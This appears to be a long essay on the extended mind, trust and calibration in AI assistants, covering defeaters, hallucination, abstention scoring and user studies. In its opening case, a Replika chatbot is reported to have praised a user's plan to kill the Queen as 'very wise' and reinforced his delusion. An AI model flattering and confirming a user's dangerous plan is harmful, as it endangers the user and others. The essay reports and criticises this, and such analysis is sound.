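On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He believed that he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, avenging a 1919 massacre by British troops. Osler, drawing on the court record, describes how Chail had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he was well trained. A psychiatric assessment found that he was suffering from psychosis, and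 a court later sentenced him for treason.

Osler argues that the delusion was spread across Chail and the chatbot Sarai. Chail always had Sarai to hand, it responded to him personally, and he relied on what it told him, much as Otto relies on his notebook. Unlike the notebook, Sarai could agree with him. It helped him develop his plan and gave him the kind of confirmation people normally get from one another, without the alarm a friend would have shown. Most people with delusions don't act on them. Osler suggests, while calling it speculation, that Sarai's agreement may have helped turn Chail's beliefs into action.

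One case can't establish that. Chail was ill, he was using a companionship app from 2021, and nobody knows what he would have done with only a diary. Osler also mentions a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in an illusion after talking to ChatGPT about whether the world is a simulation. Milder cases are more plausible. For example, a woman might tell an assistant her side of a quarrel, and it might agree that she was wronged. The assistant has only her account, and Osler points out that better fact-checking can't fix this because the facts of her private life may not be recorded anywhere.

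Chail's case suggests that paying attention to the tool is not enough. He attended closely to Sarai, even asking whether it still loved him, rather than looking through it as a blind person perceives the ground through a cane. But he had no mismatch to notice, because its replies agreed with what he already believed. An assistant that challenged him, as Sarkar recommends, would at least have given him something to disagree with.

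Osler doubts that companies will discourage such intimate conversations, since these attach people to the product. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues more generally that people may be right to distrust a system, however well designed, if they have good reason to believe that someone is using it against their interests. Scrutiny would then protect users from the operator as well as from the system's mistakes.

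### Vigilance without constant checking

A person can accept much of this and still not want to check every answer. The paper *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") adopts Nguyen's view that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and accepts that people can trust AI systems in this way. But anyone who judges a system trustworthy may be wrong, so the paper argues that vigilance should always accompany trust. Vigilance here means being disposed to suspend trust temporarily when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. It doesn't include actively searching for those signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust.

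Until something looked wrong, a user who followed this advice would behave exactly as the advocates of seamless trust would like. The advice requires less of him than Wheeler or Sarkar would, and it comes close to the condition on which Naeem and Hauser base their reply to Wheeler, that users would notice if the tool stopped being reliable. But it doesn't help the man with the two prescriptions if nothing about the false answer looks wrong. Either the developer has to give him a sign that something may be wrong, or he has to look for errors he has no particular reason to suspect.

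## The case for seamless use that stops when the tool fails

Naeem and Hauser argue that people can use a tool without thinking about it and still form their beliefs responsibly, as long as something draws their attention back to the tool when it goes wrong. They accept Wheeler's point that people who stop noticing an AI system may take on its errors, but they don't conclude that designers should keep every such system noticeable.

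### Three replies to Wheeler

Some tools fail so often that nobody can use them without paying attention. Many early users of EarSpeak, the imaginary aid for blind people, kept using their canes because the device missed closed doors. Naeem and Hauser reason that a tool this unreliable will rarely become phenomenally transparent, so people will rarely accept its errors without noticing.

They then vary the story of Amna, who sent her EarSpeak back. In the new version she can't return it, so she decides to believe the device when it speaks and to conclude nothing when it is silent. Following the rule takes less effort over time, until she uses EarSpeak without noticing it. The device is as faulty as before, but her way of using it is now reliable, which is the reliability Naeem and Hauser care about.

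Amna could work out her rule because she walked into the doors that EarSpeak missed. Chatbot errors are rarely so obvious. ChatGPT did badly on the pharmacists' questions in 2023, yet users of such chatbots soon stopped noticing the interface. A tool can evidently be easy to use even when it is very unreliable on a subject, because its wrong answers are as easy to read as its right ones.

People can also inspect a tool that they normally use without noticing. Suppose Saira's EarSpeak has worked well for months and then starts to miss tables. She is a computer engineer with access to the code, so she studies it and finds out why she has been bumping into them. She could even use EarSpeak to examine the output of her diagnostic software. But she only looked because she had been bumping into tables, and being able to inspect a tool is little help to someone who has no reason to suspect it.

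Naeem and Hauser's most important reply is that a user can notice a failure in the middle of smooth use. Saira is standing in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak is silent. The mismatch makes her aware of the device and aware that it is failing. Naeem and Hauser compare her to someone who glimpses a lion in the shadows of a city street. That person knows there are no lions there, so they dismiss the sight and remember that their eyes can fail in the dark. People rely on their eyes without thinking about it until something like this happens, and Naeem and Hauser think people can rely on AI in the same way.

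### Two kinds of integration

Naeem and Hauser distinguish two things that philosophers call "integration". Metaphysical integration, or cognitive extension, makes an outside resource part of a person's thinking. Epistemic integration means that the person would become aware if the resource stopped being reliable. Wheeler's shopper, who no longer notices the display on her trolley, has at most the metaphysical kind, because she has no way of telling when the display's classifications are wrong.

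Strictly speaking, people epistemically integrate a way of forming beliefs, not a device. The method must already be reliable, meaning it produces far more true beliefs than false ones, and its results must fit with the person's other beliefs. A person can therefore integrate an assistant for some questions and not for others. A cook who has asked an assistant for recipes for years may notice at once when it suggests ten times too much salt, but may miss an equally bad mistake about her taxes.

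Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to epistemic integration. On the reflective route, a person starts by learning when and why the tool works. Saira reads about EarSpeak's updates and follows blogs where engineers describe fixing such systems, so by the time she stops noticing the device, she knows what a failure would look like. Naeem and Hauser consider this route ideal but often unavailable for AI, because even the engineers who build a neural network may not know why it is reliable or in which contexts. An expert's word or a record of past accuracy can partly make up for that missing knowledge.

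The non-reflective route takes longer but requires no understanding of how the tool works. A person uses it often, for many purposes, and forms further beliefs from its results. When EarSpeak announces a door, for example, she reaches out and finds a handle. After thousands of such uses, the tool's results are so closely connected to her other beliefs that a failure conflicts with some of them, and she senses that something is wrong without having looked for it. Clark would be satisfied with an unconscious adjustment, but Naeem and Hauser require her to become aware of the problem. They admit that she has no defence until this sensitivity develops, and they want designers to help her develop it sooner.

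As with the camera for blind people, this works only if the user finds out when she is wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about history and medicine may not find out, and years of use would then make her familiar with the assistant but no better at noticing its failures.

Pritchard once allowed for a more passive kind of integration, which requires only that a person use a process for long enough and get true beliefs from it. Naeem and Hauser set this aside because it wouldn't help anyone notice when a tool begins to fail. They note that people who accept passive integration could be content with AI that is reliable over a long period, which is close to what advocates of seamless trust want.

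### Defeaters

Whether Saira notices a failure depends on what else she knows. In philosophy, a defeater is information that counts against a belief or against the reliability of its source. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief itself is false. Naeem and Hauser imagine a cardiologist who has used a surgical AI for years and no longer thinks about it. One day it suggests cutting an important vein. She was trained to handle that vein with great care, so she suspects something has gone wrong and traces the fault to the AI.

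An undercutting defeater is evidence that a source is unreliable, whatever the claim. A flickering calculator provides one, and so does C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot who often says he isn't working properly. The man who asked about verapamil and Paxlovid would have a rebutting defeater if he remembered a pharmacist's warning about the two drugs, and an undercutting one if the assistant showed that it had failed to open the prescribing information. He could understand the failed lookup without knowing anything about drugs, which is why Naeem and Hauser consider undercutting defeaters especially important for general-purpose AI.

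A clash between two beliefs doesn't show which one is wrong. The cardiologist is surely right about the vein, but a surgeon with outdated training would feel the same clash when the AI's advice was better than her own judgment. Expertise makes people more likely to notice when they disagree with the AI, but it is less certain to help them resolve the disagreement correctly.

### Designing tools that fail conspicuously

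Much of Naeem and Hauser's design advice is about giving people more defeaters. They suggest that EarSpeak could report a confidence level for each object it names, so that users could learn to rely only on the high-confidence reports. They also think that tools should fail conspicuously. If EarSpeak keeps guessing after some of its functions break, Saira will go on trusting it just when she ought to stop. This is a reason for it to shut down at the first sign of trouble, even though a version that keeps guessing may seem better.

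A shutdown could also endanger Saira by leaving her in the middle of a road with no information. If the device instead announced that its output was now a guess, it would get her attention and still leave her something to go on. Both designs work only for failures that the system can detect. A calculator with a dying battery may flicker, but one with a programming error displays wrong sums as clearly as right ones. A language model usually runs normally while it produces a wrong answer, so it can fail conspicuously only if developers manage to make its stated confidence match its accuracy.

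The rest of the advice is mostly about the people who use AI. Naeem and Hauser would let only experts use expert systems such as the surgical AI. This assumes that experts keep their knowledge while using such systems. They want the public to have "ballpark" knowledge of many subjects, enough to recognise a wild error. They also want people to learn how AI systems fail, and companies to disclose their algorithms and training data so that outside experts can explain the weaknesses of particular models. Finally, they recommend that any AI prone to many subtle errors stay noticeable during use.

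### Faiza and the deep sea

Naeem and Hauser apply their view to chatbots with the example of Faiza, a non-expert who asks a GPT system where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She can reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun, because she knows the deep sea is completely dark, but she knows nothing that contradicts the answer that they eat certain rocks. She isn't sensitive to whether the system is reliable, so she hasn't epistemically integrated it. Naeem and Hauser concede that systems like ChatGPT are difficult to integrate because they cover a vast range of topics for the general public, and that ballpark knowledge will rarely be enough.

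Ballpark knowledge could even lead Faiza to reject a correct answer. Around hot springs on the ocean floor, communities of animals live off bacteria that get their energy from chemicals in the water. If she had learned at school that all life gets its energy from sunlight, she would have a rebutting defeater for a correct answer about these animals.

Rebutting defeaters catch errors that surprise people, but many errors don't surprise them. This problem arises in Naeem and Hauser's road sign example. Tiny alterations to a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a sign giving right of way. A driver who relies on the system is as likely to meet one sign as the other at a junction, so the wrong reading doesn't surprise her. Likewise, "no interaction" is an ordinary answer to a question about two drugs.

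They reply that a way of forming beliefs can be reliable even though it has always been vulnerable to rare errors like this one, and that the driver can still be using it responsibly. If people altered so many signs that the system became unreliable, the law should stop them, as it already does for tampering with signs that human drivers read. This is reasonable for road signs, but the law can't prevent chatbot errors in the same way, because most of them happen without tampering.

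The reply about rare errors also shows how little epistemic integration guarantees. It requires only that people would notice if a tool stopped being reliable, not that they would notice each mistake. Suppose an assistant has always got one drug question in a hundred wrong. When it gives the man with the two prescriptions a wrong answer, it is still as reliable as it ever was, so he could fully satisfy Naeem and Hauser's condition and still take the pills together.

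### What is left of the disagreement with Wheeler

Naeem and Hauser agree with Wheeler that chatbots that make many subtle errors should stay noticeable, but for a different reason. Wheeler objects to the unfamiliar ways in which neural networks may classify things, whereas they object only to errors that users can't catch. They would be happy for people to stop noticing an assistant that was accurate enough and signaled its failures clearly.

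They also disagree about what should happen when nothing is wrong. Wheeler wants a smart tool to attract attention from time to time even then, as music does, while Naeem and Hauser want it to stay out of the way until it fails. They observe in a note that Wheeler never explains how to find his "sweet spot" between transparency and intrusion, and they offer their account as an answer. Their design would take much less of people's time, but it makes people depend on the alarm. Someone who looks at her tool regularly might spot a fault that sets off no alarm, if she can recognise it.

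Faiza can't, at least on this subject. Like the person who got the wrong date for the Mona Lisa, she needs a second source more than she needs a noticeable chatbot. The remedy that Naeem and Hauser share with Wheeler therefore does little about the errors that worry them most.

Naeem and Hauser don't say how many subtle errors are too many. The limit should depend on how much harm an error can do, as should the decision to check an answer. Since people integrate ways of using a tool rather than the tool itself, a developer could build one assistant that stays in the background for questions about film release dates but draws attention to itself for questions about drugs.

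### Can people notice a tool that is part of their mind?

Wheeler's other reason for keeping AI noticeable is his view that people can't extend their minds with a tool they keep noticing. Several philosophers deny that a tool must be transparent, meaning unnoticed in use, to extend the mind.

Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, borrows a story from Daniel Dennett, who imagines that surgeons have moved his brain into a vat, from which it controls his body by radio. Dennett looks at his brain through the glass, giving it his full attention while still thinking with it. Real people can do something similar with neurofeedback devices, which let them watch their own brain activity and learn to control it. If a brain can remain part of the mind while its owner attends to it, Facchin argues, a notebook shouldn't have to escape attention to count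 as part of the mind either. He adds that people already attend to the tools in standard examples of cognitive extension. Tetris players look at the pieces they rotate, and people who multiply 398 by 72 on paper look at the figures they have written. A carpenter's hammer does disappear from attention, but Facchin sees no reason to count it as part of the carpenter's mind.

Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, argue that we can identify the parts of a thinking mechanism without asking how anything feels, just as a mechanic can identify a piston as part of an engine. Some researchers believe that spiders have extended cognition, although nobody can find out what a spider experiences. Smart and colleagues also argue that when a pen breaks in the middle of a long multiplication, the break both stops the pen from being part of the calculation and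 makes its owner notice it, so her noticing the pen isn't what stops it from being part of her mind. Andrada, in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, questions whether skilled use is always inattentive, and points to recent work on the role of conscious thought in skilled action.

*Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, another paper by Naeem and Hauser, defends the requirement by distinguishing between noticing a tool and having to think about it in order to use it. A scientist who watches a scan of her own brain thinks with that brain as effortlessly as if the scan were someone else's. An experienced blind user who perceives objects through a camera and vibrators could perceive the device itself in a mirror while still using it without thinking about it. But a beginner has to feel the vibrations and work out from them that there is a chair in front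 of her, so the device isn't transparent to her.

Tetris is harder to explain, because players use what they can see of a piece to slot it into place. Naeem suggests that the computer is transparent to players when they rotate pieces to find out whether they fit, but not when they put them into position. Naeem admits that only further experiments could provide evidence for this.

This defence saves the requirement by weakening it. Naeem now agrees with Facchin that people can notice a tool while it is part of their thinking, and for designers this matters more than what they call it. A permanent label warning that AI makes mistakes would keep an assistant noticeable, but the label alone would not stop the assistant from becoming part of its user's mind on either account. To prevent that on Naeem's account, a designer would have to make people reason about the assistant before they could get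 anything out of it, as Amna reasoned about EarSpeak's silences. Even that might not be enough if Facchin is right, and few people would put up with such an assistant for long.

People who value extending the mind can therefore accept visible warnings and confidence reports without giving it up. But if transparency isn't necessary, a tool too unreliable for smooth use might still extend the mind. Naeem and Hauser acknowledge in a note that this makes their first reply to Wheeler less decisive.

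### Automatic endorsement and intellectual virtue

Without the transparency requirement, Clark and Chalmers's trust conditions still include automatic endorsement. Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, argues that this conflicts with being a good thinker. He imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory who looks up historical events on his phone and repeats whatever the first websites tell him. Gotto meets Clark's conditions, so the web is part of his mind, but he is careless and doesn't think for himself. His counterpart Sgotto compares the search results, picks the most promising source, and takes longer to answer. Sgotto has virtues that Gotto lacks, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, but the web isn't part of his mind on Clark and Chalmers's account because he doesn't automatically endorse what he finds.

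Schwengerer argues that Gotto's trust can be careless in a way that trusting one's own memory is not, because outside resources are easier to corrupt. Anyone could write a false restaurant address in Otto's notebook in a few seconds, while planting a false belief in someone's brain is harder. He proposes treating cognitive extension as a matter of degree, with trust as one of several dimensions. Sgotto's use of the web scores low on trust but high on other dimensions, such as how often he relies on it, so the web can still be part of his mind to a considerable degree.

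In *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, Smart and Clowes (2021) propose that people do their careful thinking before they rely on a system. Once people have established that it is reliable for a particular purpose, they can accept its answers automatically, much as they stop monitoring a friend they know to be trustworthy. Smart and Clowes asked Google Search ten history questions and believed all ten answers to be correct. In October 2020 they also asked it what happened to the dinosaurs and got a scientific answer, whereas the philosopher Michael Lynch had reported a creationist one in 2016.

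They recognise that ten questions are too few to generalise from. The dinosaur answer suggests that Google Search had improved, but it also shows that a judgement about a system's reliability can go out of date. Smart and Clowes themselves say that people would have reason to be cautious if reliability varied from year to year. This is a bigger problem for assistants because, as Oliveira points out, AI systems can change while people are using them.

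Schwengerer (2021), in *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues*, agrees that people should investigate a system beforehand but thinks they also need to be careful while they use it. He describes carefulness as a mean between believing too readily and being afraid to believe at all. A careful reader of Wikipedia doesn't question every entry, because if she did, she would miss many true beliefs. The right amount of care depends on the situation, and people can misjudge it, partly because of the fluency effect that Maynard also describes. In later work, Schwengerer argues that user-friendly design is for this reason also "manipulation-friendly design".

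If carefulness is a mean, it doesn't have to conflict with smooth use. A person who accepts most of an assistant's answers and stops when it signals a problem may be as careful as she should be, provided she has good reason to think the signals will come when needed. Saira could rely on her own knowledge of her kitchen. The man with the two prescriptions has no such knowledge, so he would need evidence from the developer, or from someone who had tested the assistant on drug questions, that it warns him when its answer is likely to be wrong.

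## Whether assistants can be reliable enough, and say when they are not

An assistant could warn the man with the two prescriptions by stating that it has low confidence in its answer or by declining to answer. It would also have to retain the relevant facts about him, since general advice about Paxlovid is of little use if the assistant no longer has the information that he was also prescribed verapamil.

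### Measuring calibration

Stated confidence is useful only if it bears some relation to accuracy. An assistant is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a proportion p of the answers it gives at that level are correct:

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Researchers often measure how far a model falls short of this with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort its answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The formula, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give it, is

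ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

where N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and conf and acc are that bin's average confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about drugs:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 25 points |

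Its ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25, or 10 percentage points. ECE doesn't show whether a gap comes from overconfidence or underconfidence, but here both nonzero gaps come from overconfidence.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence levels are useful. This assistant got 66 answers right, so if it had stated 66% confidence in every one, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence levels wouldn't have helped the man decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar example to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The assistant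 in the table scores about 0.72, if ties count as half.

That figure is realistic. Yona and colleagues found that published AUC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. At these values, abstention, which is declining to answer when confidence is too low, withholds many right answers. If the assistant in the table answered only when it was 90% confident, it would avoid 24 of its 34 errors but withhold 26 of its 66 right answers, and a fifth of the answers it still gave would be wrong. In Yona and colleagues' own simulation, a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at an AUC of 0.95 or above.

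Both measures also evaluate an assistant only on answering questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that ECE and similar metrics, which come from classification tasks, miss many failures in AI agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, look for evidence or ask for help. An assistant might estimate its uncertainty about verapamil accurately and still not open the prescribing information.

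### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a vast amount of text. But some facts, such as people's birthdays, can't be worked out from patterns, and a model that has seen someone's birthday only once has little to go on. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

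The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing answers with judging them. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by checking whether it assigns a proposed answer more than a certain probability. If that judge often mistakes false birthdays for true ones, the model must produce false birthdays at roughly twice the judge's error rate or more. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

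This doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never make one. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, as GPT-4 was on multiple-choice questions before later training made its calibration worse.

The second stage should teach models to admit uncertainty, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine worked this way. The people whose preferences guide training also often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

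Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes honesty pay. Each question's instructions state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 60% confidence, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer. Under ordinary grading, the guess at 60% would also have been worth 0.6 points.

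A badly calibrated model can follow this rule and still end up with a negative score. If t were 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer would be about 5.7 points. The assistant in the table would answer the 50 questions where its stated confidence was 90%, but it was right on only 80% of them, so it would earn 40 points and lose about 57.

Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for benchmarks because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. They think even an arbitrary threshold is better than an unstated one. But the developer of an assistant can at least require more confidence for drug questions than for film trivia.

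### How often current models abstain

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that roughly follows this rule with t at 0.5. Wrong answers count against a model, abstentions don't, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the original version in November 2025. In autumn 2026, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

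The first and third of these models got their scores in very different ways. Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right, the most of any model. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got 22% wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on only 10%. Carbon had a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest.

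Carbon would be much safer than Fable for someone who accepts every answer without checking, although it has less knowledge. About 93% of Carbon's full answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's. If t were 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and Carbon's score would stay above zero while Fable's would be far below it. Fable might abstain more, though, if its instructions mentioned the penalty.

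Yona and colleagues suspected in May 2026 that models might never be able to perfectly separate their errors from their knowledge. On the test they examined, SimpleQA Verified, no model combined high accuracy with few errors. Carbon's results show that a model can now make few errors on hard questions, but Carbon left more than a third of them without a full answer. Its score doesn't show how many of those it would have got right.

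Good abstention also doesn't show that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model might decline at sensible moments and still be right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration and found GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 overconfident and GPT-4o slightly underconfident on the questions they used. Developers have since replaced all three models, so a developer who wants to display percentages in a current assistant would have to test its calibration, preferably with a separate test for drug questions.

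An update can also change how often a model abstains. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, so it gives more right answers and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower. A user who had learned how far to trust a direct answer from Mythos 5 would have to relearn it for Mythos 5.1, the sort of change that worries Oliveira.

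### Error rates in ordinary use

Hard tests exaggerate how often people encounter errors. Everyday questions are mostly easier, and assistants can search the web for the answers. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that in ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.5% of the claims GPT-5 Thinking made were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%.

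These models are from 2024 and 2025. Their successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses on prompts designed to resemble real conversations, according to OpenAI results reported by the online magazine AIgazine. The same comparison put GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% and 7.3%, which doesn't match the earlier chart, so the error rates evidently depend on the prompts and the grading as well as the model. Because a response usually contains several claims, a model can get more than 99% of claims right and still make a major error in about one response in 17.

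OpenAI's later announcements mostly compare one model with another. In May 2026 it said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). That is a real improvement, but the man with the prescriptions would need to know how many false claims GPT-5.3 Instant made.

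OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are far higher than in ordinary use. The test is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong. It would leave out a false "no interaction" that the user believed.

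Assistants have become much better at reporting when a tool fails. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention the problem a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Users can therefore rely more on assistants to tell them when a broken tool makes an answer less trustworthy, but an assistant can detect a broken tool far more easily than its own false belief about verapamil.

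### What people read into an assistant's wording

An assistant can also hedge instead of answering plainly or abstaining. Yona and colleagues recommend that it hedge each answer according to the model's own uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a different one. DeepSeek clearly should have hedged when it gave three different birthdays. But this kind of hedging can't expose an error that a model makes consistently. An assistant that wrongly answered "no interaction" every time would still say it was confident.

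Users may not benefit from a model's internal confidence, even when it is informative. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a model's answers to a series of questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. That confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing (0.5). Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

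People trusted an answer most when it began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

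They had no better source. Likewise, an honest "I am not sure" would help the man with the prescriptions only if it led him to ring a pharmacist.

Showing people how uncertain an AI model's answers were did not reliably make their own answers more accurate, even when they could look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Some saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the scores for each step made them check outside sources less. The researchers deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, including any that were overconfident,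 so more accurate scores might have helped more.

One possible reason for the drop in checking is that some people think a confidence score means the AI has already verified its answer, which leaves them little reason to check it themselves. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) interviewed people about confidence indicators on chatbots and found that some read a score this way, while others took it to be the probability that the answer was right or a measure of how far the sources agreed. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

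In an accompanying experiment, high confidence made people view answers more favourably until they learned which were right. After that, they lost more trust over confident wrong answers than over hesitant right ones. This gives developers a commercial reason to be cautious about subjects where users soon discover mistakes, but little reason where users rarely discover them, as with many drug questions.

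Stated uncertainty often has a small effect. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw an AI's advice without an explanation rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.68 when it wasn't.

But some wordings work much better than others. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 210 people judged whether an AI had put a puzzle piece in the right place. When the AI's messages were generic, people rated right and wrong placements about equally. When the messages were detailed and hedged, they rated the right placements 27.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Letting them see the board worked almost as well (26.6 points). In an exploratory version called "self-hedged", the difference was only 8.8 points, so hedges don't help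 much unless they are informative. For a drug question, the closest equivalent to seeing the board would be seeing the relevant passage of the prescribing information.

### What an assistant remembers about its user

An assistant's answer can be correct in general but wrong for a particular user because the assistant lacks facts about them. The assistant's software can supply those facts by keeping notes or past conversations and adding whatever seems relevant to the text the model reads before it replies. The model itself does not normally learn from a conversation with one user. If the notes mention verapamil, the assistant can warn the man about an interaction even when he asks only about Paxlovid. This could partly solve the problem in the Oxford study, where the advice depended on whether the user thought to mention a symptom.

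The notes can also cause errors. His doctor may have switched him to verapamil last month, while the assistant still has his old prescription on record. The software may have the right note and fail to retrieve it. Or the assistant may have inferred from a question he asked for his father that he takes a drug he has never taken. In all these cases, the model could reason correctly from what it was given, and its confidence might be high, because calibration on general medical questions does not measure whether the facts about this user are right.

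Users need to be able to see and correct what the assistant relies on. AI Tools Verified reported that OpenAI's May 2026 update lets users see what context ChatGPT used to personalise a reply. If the man looked there, he would see an outdated prescription. A missing one would be harder to notice, because he would have to remember that it should be there.

Errors can also pass from the assistant's memory into the user's. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, cite research in which people formed false memories after seeing misleading content made with generative AI. They imagine someone discussing an awkward conversation at a party with an assistant that had been listening. The assistant offers its own, perhaps more factual, version of events. If it had misheard, the person might replace an accurate memory with a false one.

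Wilson and colleagues think that AI memory tools may increasingly meet all four of Clark and Chalmers's trust conditions. They count the past endorsement condition as met when a user has approved of the AI's earlier outputs. But Otto had endorsed the particular entry he later read, not just its source. An assistant could come closer to Otto's notebook by asking its user to confirm each important fact before storing it. The man would have to confirm once that he takes verapamil, and again when his prescription changes, which is far less trouble than confirming every answer.

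### Which trust conditions engineering can meet

Developers can make an assistant easy to reach. They can also make it consistent enough to be worth consulting regularly, provided updates don't change its behavior without warning. Each person decides whether to make it a regular part of their life.

Wilson and colleagues expect trust to depend on how accurate the models are, but Steyvers and colleagues raised people's confidence just by making explanations longer. Developers can therefore get people to accept answers without making the answers any better. Making that acceptance reasonable takes more engineering. Developers can do it for one kind of question at a time, by testing how often the assistant gets that kind wrong and having it abstain when it is unsure. An assistant that is right in only 93% of the answers it gives is not reliable enough to be someone's only source on whether two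 drugs are safe to take together.

Only the user can give past endorsement, and only for things he already knows, such as his own prescriptions. For the answer about Paxlovid, he depends on the developer's testing and, if the assistant says it isn't sure, on his own willingness to call the pharmacist.

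## Whether users notice errors unprompted, and how errors spread

Saira noticed that EarSpeak had missed her kitchen table because she already knew the table was there. Naeem and Hauser's case for smooth use depends on real users noticing errors as she did, while Wheeler expects them to act on a tool's mistakes without noticing. Experimenters can test whether users notice by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong and counting how many of its wrong answers they accept.

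### Wrong answers that were easy to check

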